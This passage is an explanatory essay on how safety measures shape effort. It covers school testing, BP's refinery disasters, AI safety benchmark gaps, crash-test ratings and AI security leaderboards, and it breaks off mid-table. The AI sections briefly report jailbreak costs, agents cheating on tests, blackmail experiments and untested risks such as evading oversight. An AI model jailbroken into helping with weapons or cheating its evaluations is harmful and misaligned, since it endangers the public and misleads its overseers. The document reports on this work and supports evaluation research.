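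Crowding out therefore happened, but Dee and colleagues call the shift "fairly modest". Social studies lost more, 3.5 points, in schools where over half of the students qualified for free lunches. A shortage of money probably doesn't explain the change, because the same study found that the law raised spending by about $570 per student, or 7%. There is strong evidence that the tests themselves caused it.

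Pressure to raise scores in measured subjects does not always reduce learning in others. *Building on the Basics* studied Florida, which gave every public school a grade from A to F based mainly on reading and math. Students also took a science test that had no consequences for the school. The researchers compared very similar schools on either side of a cutoff between grades, where only one side faced sanctions. The schools facing sanctions improved in reading and math, and their students also did better in science.

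The researchers told Education Week (2008) that better reading and math may have helped students learn science, or that schools may have made changes that improved teaching in every subject. *k* could therefore be positive for teaching time but negative for what students learn, since a child who can read a science textbook needs less help with it. In a national study of No Child Left Behind, Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz found that pressure on schools had neutral or positive effects on reading, math and science tests that carried no consequences. Teachers without permanent contracts worked longer hours in the grades that counted, so some of the extra effort was new rather than taken from other work.

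These results are reassuring about science but less so about other subjects, because neither study reports results for history, art or music. Reading probably helps with history, but extra math is unlikely to teach students music. Both studies also compare schools under more pressure with schools under less, so they could miss an effect common to all schools. The time spent on a subject is not a reliable guide to how much students learn. According to Dee and colleagues, most of the additional time went to reading, where earlier research had found no clear improvement, while fourth-grade math scores rose substantially.

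### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers were restarting a unit after maintenance and overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. An alarm that should have warned them failed, the liquid overflowed through a vent stack, and the vapor caught fire. The people who died were contractors in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close to the unit.

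After the accident, a BP spokesman said the company had reduced workplace injury rates at the Texas City refinery by 70%, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. He said the lower rates had led BP "to believe that conditions at the refinery were improving".

BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker Panel, distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety is about accidents such as slips, trips and falls. Process safety is about keeping dangerous materials under control, and the panel's definition, as quoted in EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007), starts with preventing leaks.

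Slips and explosions have different causes. A slip usually involves one person and a visible hazard, such as a wet floor. Slips are common, so managers soon learn whether better shoes and handrails have worked. An explosion usually requires several safeguards to fail together, such as a gauge, an alarm and a relief valve. Each can be broken for months without hurting anyone, as long as the others work.

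Suppose a dangerous overflow happens only if three safeguards fail at the same time. If each fails 1% of the time when needed, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million times. If poor maintenance raises each failure rate to 10%, all three will fail together once in a thousand times. An overflow is then a thousand times more likely, but a refinery that needed these safeguards 100 times a year would still have about a 90% chance of getting through the year without one, and its injury rate could fall during that year. In practice the danger may be greater, because poor maintenance can disable several safeguards at once.

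Injury rates were a poor guide to process safety at BP. The best argument for using them as a general measure is that a company that manages one kind of safety well might be expected to manage the other well too. Izundu, an editor at the Oil & Gas Journal, quotes the panel's finding that BP had achieved "significant improvement in personal safety performance" but had mistaken it for evidence of acceptable process safety. The panel found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries, not only Texas City. BP had paid for the panel's work, but Carolyn Merritt, who led the federal agency investigating the explosion, called it thorough and independent (Merritt, in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*).

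BP also had better information than the injury rate. Federal investigators found that its own audits and reports had already identified many of the safety problems behind the accident (Dittrick, 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). A measure of process safety might have made those warnings harder to ignore, but BP's managers did not need a new measure to learn about the problems.

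### The measure or the budget

The panel's finding shows that BP misread its injury rate, but not that the rate caused the neglect. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) lists process safety metrics among its key issues, along with safety culture and regulatory oversight. But the board put much of the blame on money. Merritt, who led it, said that cost-cutting, production pressure and a failure to invest had caused "a progressive deterioration of safety", according to Convenience Store News' *BP, OSHA Get 'F' in Government's Final Report*. The refinery's previous owner, Amoco, had cut costs in the 1990s. BP took over the refinery when the companies merged at the end of that decade, and soon ordered a further 25% cut in fixed spending.

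BP disagreed. Its spokesman told the Oil & Gas Journal that the company's own investigation had not found past budget decisions to be a critical factor or an immediate cause. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a budget cut is rarely the immediate cause of an accident but can leave a gauge unrepaired years before anyone needs it. BP also had more reason than the board to play down the effect of its spending decisions.

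The two-task model helps separate the effect of a measure from the effect of a smaller budget. In this example, the measured work is the prevention of slips and falls, and the unmeasured work is the upkeep of safeguards against explosions. The table again uses a *k* of 0.5 and treats budget cuts as a 50% increase in the cost of all safety work.

| Situation | Preventing slips and falls | Maintaining safeguards against explosions |
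|---|---|---|
| No bonus, no cuts | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Budget cuts only | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Bonus of 0.5 for fewer injuries | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.22 |

In the model, budget cuts alone reduce both kinds of work equally. At Texas City the injury rate improved while the safeguards got worse, which looks more like the last row. BP's attention to injury rates therefore plausibly influenced where the cuts did the most damage. But preventing falls can be much cheaper than replacing old equipment, so managers might have protected fall prevention even without a reward for it. Neither inquiry based its published conclusions on a record of money or staff moving from maintenance to injury prevention because of the injury rate.

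The injury rate probably did more harm by hiding the effects of the cuts. A manager who reduces spending and then sees injuries fall has reason to think the savings were safe and to look for more. Unlike the shift of teaching time in schools, this can happen without anyone moving work toward the measure, and it can happen when *k* is zero.

The evidence is clearer that injury rates influenced the government's safety inspectors. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) gave priority to workplaces where many people got hurt. CBS News reported that the Chemical Safety Board called this important but concluded that it had reduced attention to rare catastrophes like the one at Texas City. Inspectors have limited time, so a visit to a warehouse with many back injuries can mean one fewer visit to a refinery. OSHA's enforcement director, Richard Fairfax, defended the agency's efforts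 to send its resources where they were needed.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that BP appoint a board member with process safety expertise, improve its incident reporting and use new safety indicators. The oil industry later developed a standard set of such indicators. The Department of Energy (2007) sent its facilities an advisory about the Baker Panel's findings because process safety matters at those sites too.

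Five years after Texas City, a similar contrast appeared on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico. On April 20, 2010, executives from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. That evening, oil and gas burst out of the well and exploded, killing 11 people. The cement at the bottom of the well had failed to seal it, and the crew had misread a pressure test that should have warned them. Neither problem would have added to the injury count before the blowout.

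The presidential commission that investigated the disaster blamed it mainly on management failures at BP, Transocean and the contractor Halliburton. It found that many of the decisions that made a blowout more likely had also saved the companies time and money, intentionally or not. The commission did not conclude that the injury record had caused those decisions, so the case is weak evidence of crowding out, though it is much stronger evidence that a crew can be good at avoiding everyday injuries even when a major accident is close.

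## What AI safety tests leave out

Little is public about how AI developers divide their safety staff and budgets, so researchers looking for neglected work have mostly counted published material such as benchmark questions and research papers. Based on these counts, the gaps are almost certainly large, but a popular benchmark is only one of several possible reasons for them.

### How 210 benchmarks test for safety

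Yu and colleagues searched conference proceedings and a preprint library for papers that presented a benchmark and mentioned a topic such as alignment, bias, privacy or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). They defined AI safety broadly, as any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Two of the researchers first coded the same ten benchmarks and compared their answers. The team then divided up the rest, and a second person checked each result. After 160 benchmarks, they stopped finding new patterns, but they continued to 210 to make sure.

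They grouped the benchmarks by whether safety testers are aware of a risk and whether anyone understands it well.

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testers know of it and understand it | 170 (81%) | A fixed list of known jailbreaks |
| Testers expect it but don't fully understand it | 33 (16%) | Software that keeps altering prompts to find new jailbreaks |
| Other researchers understand it, but safety tests overlook it | 5 (2%) | Worse performance on data unlike the training data |
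| Nobody foresaw it | 2 (1%) | Herding among AI agents that interact with each other |

A language model wrote the test questions for one of the last two benchmarks, and those questions revealed kinds of behavior that nobody had predicted.

For 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result was the share of responses that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those based the distinction on earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 used their makers' judgment or a language model's labels, or had no stated basis. In 143 benchmarks (68%), the model responded only to single messages. Such tests can miss a lot. Claude Opus 4.8's results on self-harm, for example, were much better for single messages than for long conversations.

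Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative. Stopping when no new patterns appear is a good way to find the main kinds of benchmark, but it doesn't produce a random sample, so the true percentages could differ somewhat. The 81% is also partly expected, because benchmark makers mostly write tasks for risks they already know. People who look for unforeseen behavior usually explore a model freely, and a search for papers about benchmarks would miss much of their work. The imbalance matters most if a developer or regulator treats benchmarks as the whole of safety testing.

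### The EU's list of risks

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmark questions with the EU's Code of Practice, which lists abilities and tendencies that could make a model dangerous. The researchers read the public documents of five leading developers and chose five benchmarks that these companies used, plus a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorted all 194,955 questions into the Code's categories, and a question could belong to several. The model's labels had agreed well with human experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions.

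| Category in the Code | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (presenting false information as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Offensive hacking | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 | 0.004% |
| Acting autonomously | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
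| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

Prandi and colleagues describe the percentages as shares of the questions relevant to regulation, but by their own counts the percentages are shares of all questions. None of the questions tested whether AI systems might collude with one another.

The study's main limit is its choice of benchmarks. MMLU, which is drawn from academic and professional exams, supplied 59% of the questions, and the social bias test BBQ supplied another 30%. Exam questions in law or chemistry do little to test whether a model can copy itself. The researchers left out dedicated tests of AI agents, as well as a biological risk test that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used. They acknowledge that companies commission confidential evaluations from groups such as METR. Anthropic had also published its blackmail experiments two months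 earlier.

The 61.6% figure is also less informative than it looks. The classification treated most factual questions as tests for hallucination, because a wrong answer is a false statement. It counted 1,852 of the 2,500 expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully, which is implausible for an academic exam.

*Bench-2-CoP* is therefore good evidence that the general benchmarks developers advertised in 2025 measured almost nothing about the Code's most serious risks, though it is no evidence that nobody was testing for them.

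Newer tests cover some of what earlier ones leave out. Petrova and Burden's scenarios include resistance to human control, for example, and Gray Swan tests agents for cheating. In September 2026, Emmerson and colleagues combined 1,188 tasks from 19 public benchmarks into a dashboard that scores models on the Code's four main risks, including loss of control. They gave 18 models each task in its original form, in several altered versions, and as part of a simulated job with documents and an earlier conversation.

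Models with similar scores on the original prompts sometimes scored very differently in the simulated jobs. Qwen 3.7 Flash scored 81 on the original tasks and Grok 4.3 scored 80, but in the simulated jobs Qwen scored 64 and Grok scored 83. When the researchers counted only a model's worst response to each task, scores fell by 15 to 37 points. Some of these differences may come from the rewriting. A person who compared 96 rewritten tasks with the originals judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only half of the paraphrased tasks about manipulation did.

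The dashboard can include a risk only if a benchmark for it already exists, and Emmerson and colleagues warn that some harms are weakly represented or absent. Of the 12,039 responses graded by both of its AI judges, only 550 (under 5%) concerned loss of control. These figures exclude tasks that a program graded by a fixed rule. Users may not notice such gaps. In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent.

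### What safety researchers study

Safety papers are also spread unevenly across topics. For *Whose Safety?*, a study of how the field treats racial harm, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,182 were mainly about safety. Among the safety papers, 35% were on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), 19% on red teaming and 18% on alignment training. About 94% relied on automated metrics, and only 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems.

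The classification used only titles and abstracts, and its narrow definition of safety put most work on bias and privacy under ethics. It also left out preprints, company reports and the conferences' special tracks for benchmarks. This makes some subjects look more neglected than they are. For instance, Silva counted just 11 papers on testing for dangerous capabilities, but developers publish many such tests in the documents that accompany a new model.

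In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked at how much research deals with what happens after release, examining generative AI papers by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' concerned high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. None covered addiction to AI or the relationships people form with it. Only four papers dealt with moderation and filtering, although many companies rely on both to keep released products safe.

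In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 for work on how AI affects people's thinking and mental health. They found ten, none of them about deskilling, the loss of skills through reliance on AI. More than 2,000 papers from the same year were about AI safety in some form. This search and the one by Strauss and colleagues both used keywords, so they could miss papers that used other terms.

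The table compares these findings with six kinds of safety work that have no widely used public score. Model weights are the files that contain a trained model, and a thief could copy them.

| Safety work | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Security of model weights | No separate category in Silva's list of subjects |
| Monitoring | 18 of 2,182 safety papers (Silva), including work on monitoring before release |
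| Incident response | No separate category in Silva's list |
| Effects on users over months | 10 of about 18,000 papers on thinking and mental health (Chalkidis and Søgaard), over any length of time |
| Interactions among many agents | 19 of 2,182 safety papers (Silva) |
| Organizational practice | 13 of 2,182 safety papers on audits and outside evaluation, 21 on policy and governance (Silva) |

All three studies counted papers, not staff or money. This matters most for security and incident response. A team that protects model weights has good reason not to publish its methods, and people who handle incidents may never write a research paper. Either kind of team could be large without appearing in these counts.

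### Evaluators' time and money

Evaluators often can't test everything they would like to. In July 2026, some told Axios they were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Outside researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and a usage cap keeps them from running large tests in time. Larger tests also need more computing power.

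Under such a cap, a broader test of one problem leaves less room for testing others. Testing every task in its original wording, in four altered versions and in one simulated job requires six times as many responses as testing the original wording alone. The simulated jobs are also long. Emmerson and colleagues aimed for roughly 1,000 to 2,600 words of instructions and documents in each.

Realistic tests can be expensive to build. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, with serious software flaws that nobody had published. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Even ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, far more than a list of harmful prompts.

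Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said evaluators get short deadlines and limited access because developers let them in voluntarily. Evaluators therefore have to stay on developers' "good side", which may also discourage them from testing subjects a developer would rather avoid. Testing shortly before release also misses some dangers. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation group Apollo Research, argued that a misaligned model could already do harm during training or the developer's own tests.

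These accounts come from a handful of people, but they make it plausible that different tests compete for the same resources. When they do, rewarding measured work crowds out the rest. However, an evaluator with three days and a capped connection would probably choose quick, ready-made tests even if nobody published the results.

### Whether benchmarks caused the gaps

Prandi and colleagues write that the dominance of questions on hallucination, bias and unreliability "crowds out the evaluation of other critical risk factors". Their data show only how many questions there are on each subject, not whether people would have written more questions about self-replication if they had written fewer about hallucination.

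Some questions are more likely missing because the abilities they would test are new. MMLU appeared in 2020, when no model could do AI research on its own, so there was little reason to test for that. This explanation gets weaker every year as models that can do such research become common.

Other gaps probably have more to do with how hard the harm is to measure. Anyone can check whether a response contains instructions for a weapon. To find out whether a chatbot weakens people's ability to write, researchers would have to follow its users and a comparison group for months, and the developer might replace the model before they finished. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that researchers under pressure to publish prefer problems where they can expect quick progress. They also mention regulation, companies' commercial interests and industry's influence on universities, but say that this list rests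 heavily on their own perception.

Secrecy affects research on deployed systems most. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the developers can see how people use their products and what goes wrong. Records of such use and failures could help someone sue a developer or reveal its methods to a competitor, so developers have reason to keep them private. The researchers also found signs that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. A lack of papers about deployed products could therefore mean either that companies don't do the work or that they don't publish it.

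A benchmark gives researchers a ready-made set of questions, so the next paper on the same subject takes less work. This can draw researchers to the subject even if no buyer or regulator cares about the score. A neglected subject may look harder than it is partly because nobody has built the tools for it yet.

Interpretability has no well-known public score like a refusal rate, yet it is the largest subject in Silva's count, so benchmarks haven't simply crowded it out. Interpretability and monitoring together fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, constraining and testing models rose from 18% to 60%. The number of papers on interpretability and monitoring still rose from about 19 to about 417, because the total number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282. The change in shares looks like a move toward work that is easier to score, but chatbots also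 became popular during those years and gave researchers much more to attack and defend.

More papers don't rule out crowding out, because the neglected work might have grown even faster without the benchmark. A convincing study would have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. One method, called difference-in-differences, compares developers that people began to judge by a score with similar developers that they did not:

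*effect = change in neglected work at the judged developers − change at the others*

Suppose the developers judged by the score expand their incident response teams from 20 people to 22 on average, while the others expand theirs from 20 to 30. The estimated effect is 2 − 10 = −8 people, even though both averages rose. The researchers would need staff or budget records from several years before the score appeared, to check that team sizes in the two groups had been following the same trend. They would also need to know whether the work the score measures gained people. If it did not, a smaller safety budget would be a more likely explanation than crowding out.

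Finding a comparison group is the hardest part, because the same public scores cover most large developers. Researchers could compare research topics instead of developers, as others have done for AI research. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) examined papers that started new topics at one large conference, and matched each with up to five papers from the same year on other topics. Growth in a topic's share of research followed the topic-starting papers at about 7.6 times the rate of the matched ones. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) used difference-in-differences to estimate how deep learning changed citations between fields of computer science.

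Neither design would settle the question without changes. Both measure how much a popular topic grows or influences other fields, but testing for crowding out requires measuring what other topics lose. A benchmark may also become popular because interest in its subject was already growing, and it would then seem to have caused that growth.

No study of this kind seems to exist yet for AI safety benchmarks. Artificial Analysis's Safety Index could be used for one, because it rewards refusals but so far leaves out data privacy, deception and sycophancy. Researchers could ask developers now how many people work on each of these subjects and ask again in a year or two. If later versions of the index add some of the missing subjects, the researchers could also check whether staff move toward them.

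## Crash-test ratings and the case for a single public score

A public score can also draw effort to safety work that companies would otherwise neglect, and the best evidence for this comes from cars. Buyers can't test a car's crash safety themselves before buying it, so a company that builds a stronger frame has trouble proving that its cars are worth the extra money. Crash-test ratings provide that proof cheaply, because one organization can crash a few cars and publish results that millions of buyers can use.

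Two organizations rate cars in the United States. The federal agency NHTSA awards up to five stars. IIHS, the insurers' research group, grades cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor on each of its tests and gives its Top Safety Pick awards to those that do well on a whole set of them. IIHS tests about 200 of the more than 400 models on the market each year, and NHTSA about three dozen, according to AARP's *What Do Vehicle Safety Ratings Actually Mean?*

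NHTSA runs a frontal crash into a wall, two side crashes and a rollover test. Since 2010 it has combined the results into an overall star rating using a weighted average, as AAA's *Safety Ratings* explains. Carmakers have had to print star ratings on the window stickers of new cars since 2006.

NHTSA tells buyers to compare overall scores among cars of similar size and weight. A car that hits a wall at 35 mph loses about 35 mph, whatever it weighs. In a head-on collision in which two cars end up stuck together,

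*change in one car's speed = closing speed × the other car's mass ÷ the combined mass*

If a 1,500 kg car and a 2,500 kg car collide head-on, each traveling at 35 mph, the lighter car's velocity changes by about 44 mph and the heavier car's by about 26 mph. Both cars could have five stars, but the crash would be much more violent for the people in the lighter one.

### Better ratings and fewer deaths

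In IIHS's original side test, which began in 2003, a 1,500 kg barrier shaped like the front of an SUV or pickup hits the driver's side at 31 mph. Engineers measure the forces on two dummies and how far the barrier pushes the car's structure into the cabin. Only 17% of the cars tested in 2003 earned a good grade, but every car tested in 2010 did.

These grades would matter little if carmakers had improved only their test results. In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, Teoh and Lund therefore compared the grades with driver deaths between 2000 and 2009. They studied only cars with standard side airbags for the head and torso, so whether a car had these airbags can't explain any difference in deaths between grades.

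| Driver's grade in the side test | Driver deaths per million cars registered for a year | Driver deaths per 100,000 drivers in left-side crashes | Risk of death in a left-side crash compared with poor, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4.35 | 92 | 70% lower |
| Acceptable | 6.81 | 136 | 64% lower |
| Marginal | 12.32 | 190 | 49% lower |
| Poor | 17.11 | 347 | – |

The last column adjusts for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. The two death rates help rule out the possibility that better-rated cars had fewer deaths per registered car simply because careful drivers bought them and crashed less often. If that were the reason, the advantage would have shrunk among drivers who had already crashed. But the gap between good and poor hardly changed, from 75% per registered car to 73% among drivers who had crashed.

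The study can't prove that better side protection caused the whole difference. It didn't adjust for a car's age, so other improvements in newer models could explain part of it. Both researchers worked for IIHS, but the deaths come from a government census of fatal crashes, which other researchers can analyze too. A later IIHS study, *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* (Teoh and Arbelaez, 2022), compared individual measurements from the test with driver deaths through 2016.

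The evidence on a newer frontal test is weaker but supports the same conclusion. By 2012 almost every car did well in IIHS's older "moderate overlap" test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. In an IIHS study of frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of those cars, about a quarter involved a smaller overlap, as when a front corner hits a tree. Such a crash can miss the car's main impact-absorbing structure. IIHS therefore began driving cars at 40 mph into a rigid barrier that covers 25% of their width, on the driver's side.

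About 10% of cars earned a good grade at first, and 40% earned a poor one. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of them then earned a good grade. The manufacturers most often strengthened the cabin, for example by using a different material or adding a few millimeters of thickness.

Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, found that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for cars rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal, though the last figure could be due to chance. Crash records don't identify small overlaps, so the study had to include all frontal crashes. If small overlaps caused a quarter of the deaths and the redesign helped only in those crashes, a 12% reduction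 overall would mean a 48% reduction (0.12 ÷ 0.25) in the crashes the test imitates.

### The untested side of the car

IIHS tested the driver's side because every car on the road has a driver, but many have no passenger. In 2016 its engineers crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger's side, all of which had good grades for the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the grades they would have received for the passenger's side.

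| Vehicle | Passenger's side | What the engineers found |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly more damage to the cabin than on the driver's side |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Nearly identical damage, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more damage |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Looked symmetrical, but had much more damage |
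| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Visibly asymmetrical; structure pushed in up to 10 inches farther, and a door pillar tore off |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Looked symmetrical, but had much more damage |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Visibly asymmetrical; structure pushed in up to 13 inches farther, and the door opened |

Some of the difference between the two sides has an innocent explanation. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side, and the small gaps for the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between tests. But that can't explain the RAV4's result. When IIHS ran the older moderate overlap test on its passenger side, the car earned a good grade. Becky Mueller, who led the study, noted that countries where people drive on the left run the moderate overlap test on that side, whereas only IIHS ran the small overlap test. The RAV4 protected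 its passenger badly in the small overlap crash, which nobody had been testing on that side.

People usually cite the experiment as an example of companies designing for a test, but it is also unusually good evidence that the rating worked. Car safety improves over several years for many reasons, such as new laws and cheaper airbags, but these affect both sides of a car. A large difference between the two sides of the same car is therefore hard to explain without the test.

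IIHS didn't crash older versions of the same SUVs, so the results don't show whether carmakers had reduced passenger protection since 2012. David Zuby, IIHS's chief research officer, said the institute had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, and buyers couldn't tell from a good grade that it covered only the driver's seat.

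IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. FenderBender (2018) reported that IIHS required a good or acceptable passenger-side rating for its highest award for 2018, Top Safety Pick+. Five of the next seven small SUVs earned a good grade, according to *IIHS Evaluates Seven Small SUVs in New Crash Test* (2018). The Ford Escape got a poor grade. Ford had reinforced only the driver's side for the 2017 model year, Mueller explained in The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018). By 2023 virtually every car that IIHS tested earned a good grade on both sides, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

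### When almost every car gets the top grade

A rating that works will eventually stop helping people choose, because nearly every car gets a top score. Carmakers then have little reason to improve further. NHTSA's star ratings had this problem by the late 2000s. The agency changed its tests for 2011 models partly because ratings had improved, and said the new data would better distinguish between vehicles.

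IIHS did the same with its side test in 2021, when it introduced a more severe version to reflect the higher-speed crashes that were still killing people. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021) reported that only one of the first 20 small SUVs tested earned a good grade. Some of the other 19 came from model lines that had done well for years. A buyer who compared grades from different years might have wrongly concluded that the cars had become more dangerous.

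The small overlap test also has a limitation that a second barrier would not fix, because its dummy represents an average-size man. Safety testers relied mainly on male-sized dummies for decades. A seat belt and airbag that suit an average-size man may not suit a small woman, who sits closer to the wheel. Women were more than half of the drivers in the left-side crashes that Teoh and Lund studied. Teoh and Monfort adjusted for sex, but their 12% is an average over men and women, so the benefit for women could be smaller. IIHS has used dummies the size of a small woman in its side test since 2003, which shows that using a male-sized dummy was not a technical necessity.

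### The argument for public AI scores

People who want public scores for AI hope for a similar effect. Zico Kolter of Gray Swan wants its tracker to start a "race to the top" on safety, according to iAfrica. Such a race can't start while each developer describes its safeguards in its own way. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that developers usually compare a new model with their previous one. That comparison can show that a company has improved, but not whether its model is harder to misuse than a competitor's. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* also finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare.

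A public score puts most pressure on the companies at the bottom, and for misuse those companies matter most. Someone who wants help with a weapon can try several models and needs only one to give in:

*attacker's cost = the lowest cost of breaking any available model*

In FAR.AI's July test, it took $58 to find a jailbreak for Grok 4.5, the weakest model. If the developers of the two strongest models had made them ten times as expensive to break, an attacker free to choose any model would still have paid $58. Strengthening Grok 4.5 would have raised that cost immediately, but only up to the cost of breaking the next weakest model.

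*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimal standard. A model meets it if no known or easily found combination of popular jailbreaks reliably gets the model to help with cyberattacks or weapons that could cause mass casualties. Developers can meet it with defenses that others have described publicly and already use. Passing doesn't prove that a model is secure, but a model that fails lacks protection that its competitors have shown to be practical. A minimal standard avoids much of the trouble with rankings, since nobody has to decide whether a model that scores 93 is safer than one that scores 91.

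Public scores also cost less than the alternatives. One organization can test a model for thousands of buyers, and a government with a small testing budget can use the results to decide which models need a closer look. Researchers in countries that distrust each other can compete on the same benchmark without first agreeing on a treaty. Even a flawed benchmark has an advantage over a company's assurance that it follows best practices, because critics can see what the benchmark measures and say what is wrong with it.

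This is a strong case, but the comparison with cars fits some AI risks better than others. People who buy a car with a good side-test grade protect themselves and their families. A company whose agent reads email has the same kind of reason to look up prompt injection results. It gains much less from choosing a chatbot that won't help a stranger build a weapon, since the victims would probably be other people. For that risk, pressure is more likely to come from regulators and public purchasing rules than from ordinary customers.

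### What crash tests had that AI scores lack

Developers of AI scores seem willing to extend them. Timm and colleagues promise to expand the minimal standard as attacks and defenses change, and Gray Swan has already released a second version of its prompt injection benchmark. They will have to update their scores faster than IIHS did, which took five years to start rating the passenger's side. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate was under 1% when Gray Swan launched its tracker, so that test may soon be of little use for judging the best models.

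Extending a test may not be enough, because gaming an AI benchmark can be easier than gaming a crash test. Carmakers know in advance how IIHS will crash their cars, but a frame that passes is still stronger on the road. A model that has seen a benchmark's questions may score well without being any safer, so Gray Swan keeps its questions private.

The testers are not equally independent. IIHS is funded by insurers, which pay when people get hurt and so gain from a test that predicts injuries. FAR.AI is a nonprofit. Gray Swan sells security testing to AI developers, according to its *Research-First AI Security*, and its co-founder Kolter has sat on OpenAI's board, according to *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*. OpenAI's models did well on cheating, but that isn't evidence of bias, since on prompt injection Google's models did best and a model from Nvidia, Gray Swan's partner on 12 benchmarks,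 did worst. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Even so, a carmaker would probably object if a competitor's director had co-founded the crash-test laboratory.

The most important gap is the lack of a check against real harm. Gray Swan argues that "a model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems" where more is at stake, as TechRadar reported. That is plausible, but so was the idea that a car which protects its driver also protects the passenger. To test it as Teoh and Lund tested the side ratings, researchers would calculate for each model

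*harm rate = confirmed incidents ÷ tasks performed*

They would then adjust for the kind of work and see whether models with better scores caused less harm. The government publishes a count of car deaths and an estimate of crashes, but the equivalent numbers for AI agents aren't public. Many victims of a prompt injection may never notice it, and only developers know roughly how many tasks their models perform. OpenAI found that better scores on one of its alignment tests went with better behavior in real use, which is encouraging, but the company was checking its own test with its own data.

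Checking a rating against real crashes also takes years. Teoh and Lund's study used 357 deaths from ten years of crashes, and IIHS published its study of the small overlap test 11 years after the test began. Developers replace AI models within months. IIHS started rating cars without waiting for such studies, so the lack of them is no reason to withhold AI scores. However, it designed the small overlap test around crashes that were already killing people, whereas many AI benchmarks start from harms that their makers imagine.

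For the worst misuse, counting incidents would come too late to be useful. FAR.AI's test counts an answer as harmful if it is specific, relevant and complete enough to act on. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly assess whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. They cite research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make capable models' answers much worse, and they plan to measure ability in later versions. Until then, a jailbreak price of $58 shows how easily someone can get an answer, but not how much it would help them obtain a weapon.

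## Ways to measure safety more broadly

A single score is too narrow if it covers only one kind of failure or comes only from tests, not from real use. Some remedies keep the test scores but don't average them. Others use different evidence, such as near misses, the developer's reasoning or what outsiders see when they work inside the company.

### Profiles with minimums

A profile lists a system's test results separately. A buyer or regulator can then set a minimum for each, so a very good result on one test can't make up for a bad one on another. The table adds a third model to the hypothetical Models A and B, whose ranking depended on the weights.

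| Model | Refusal | Resisting prompt injection | Honest reporting | Average | With a minimum of 0.80 on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.843 | Fails on prompt injection |
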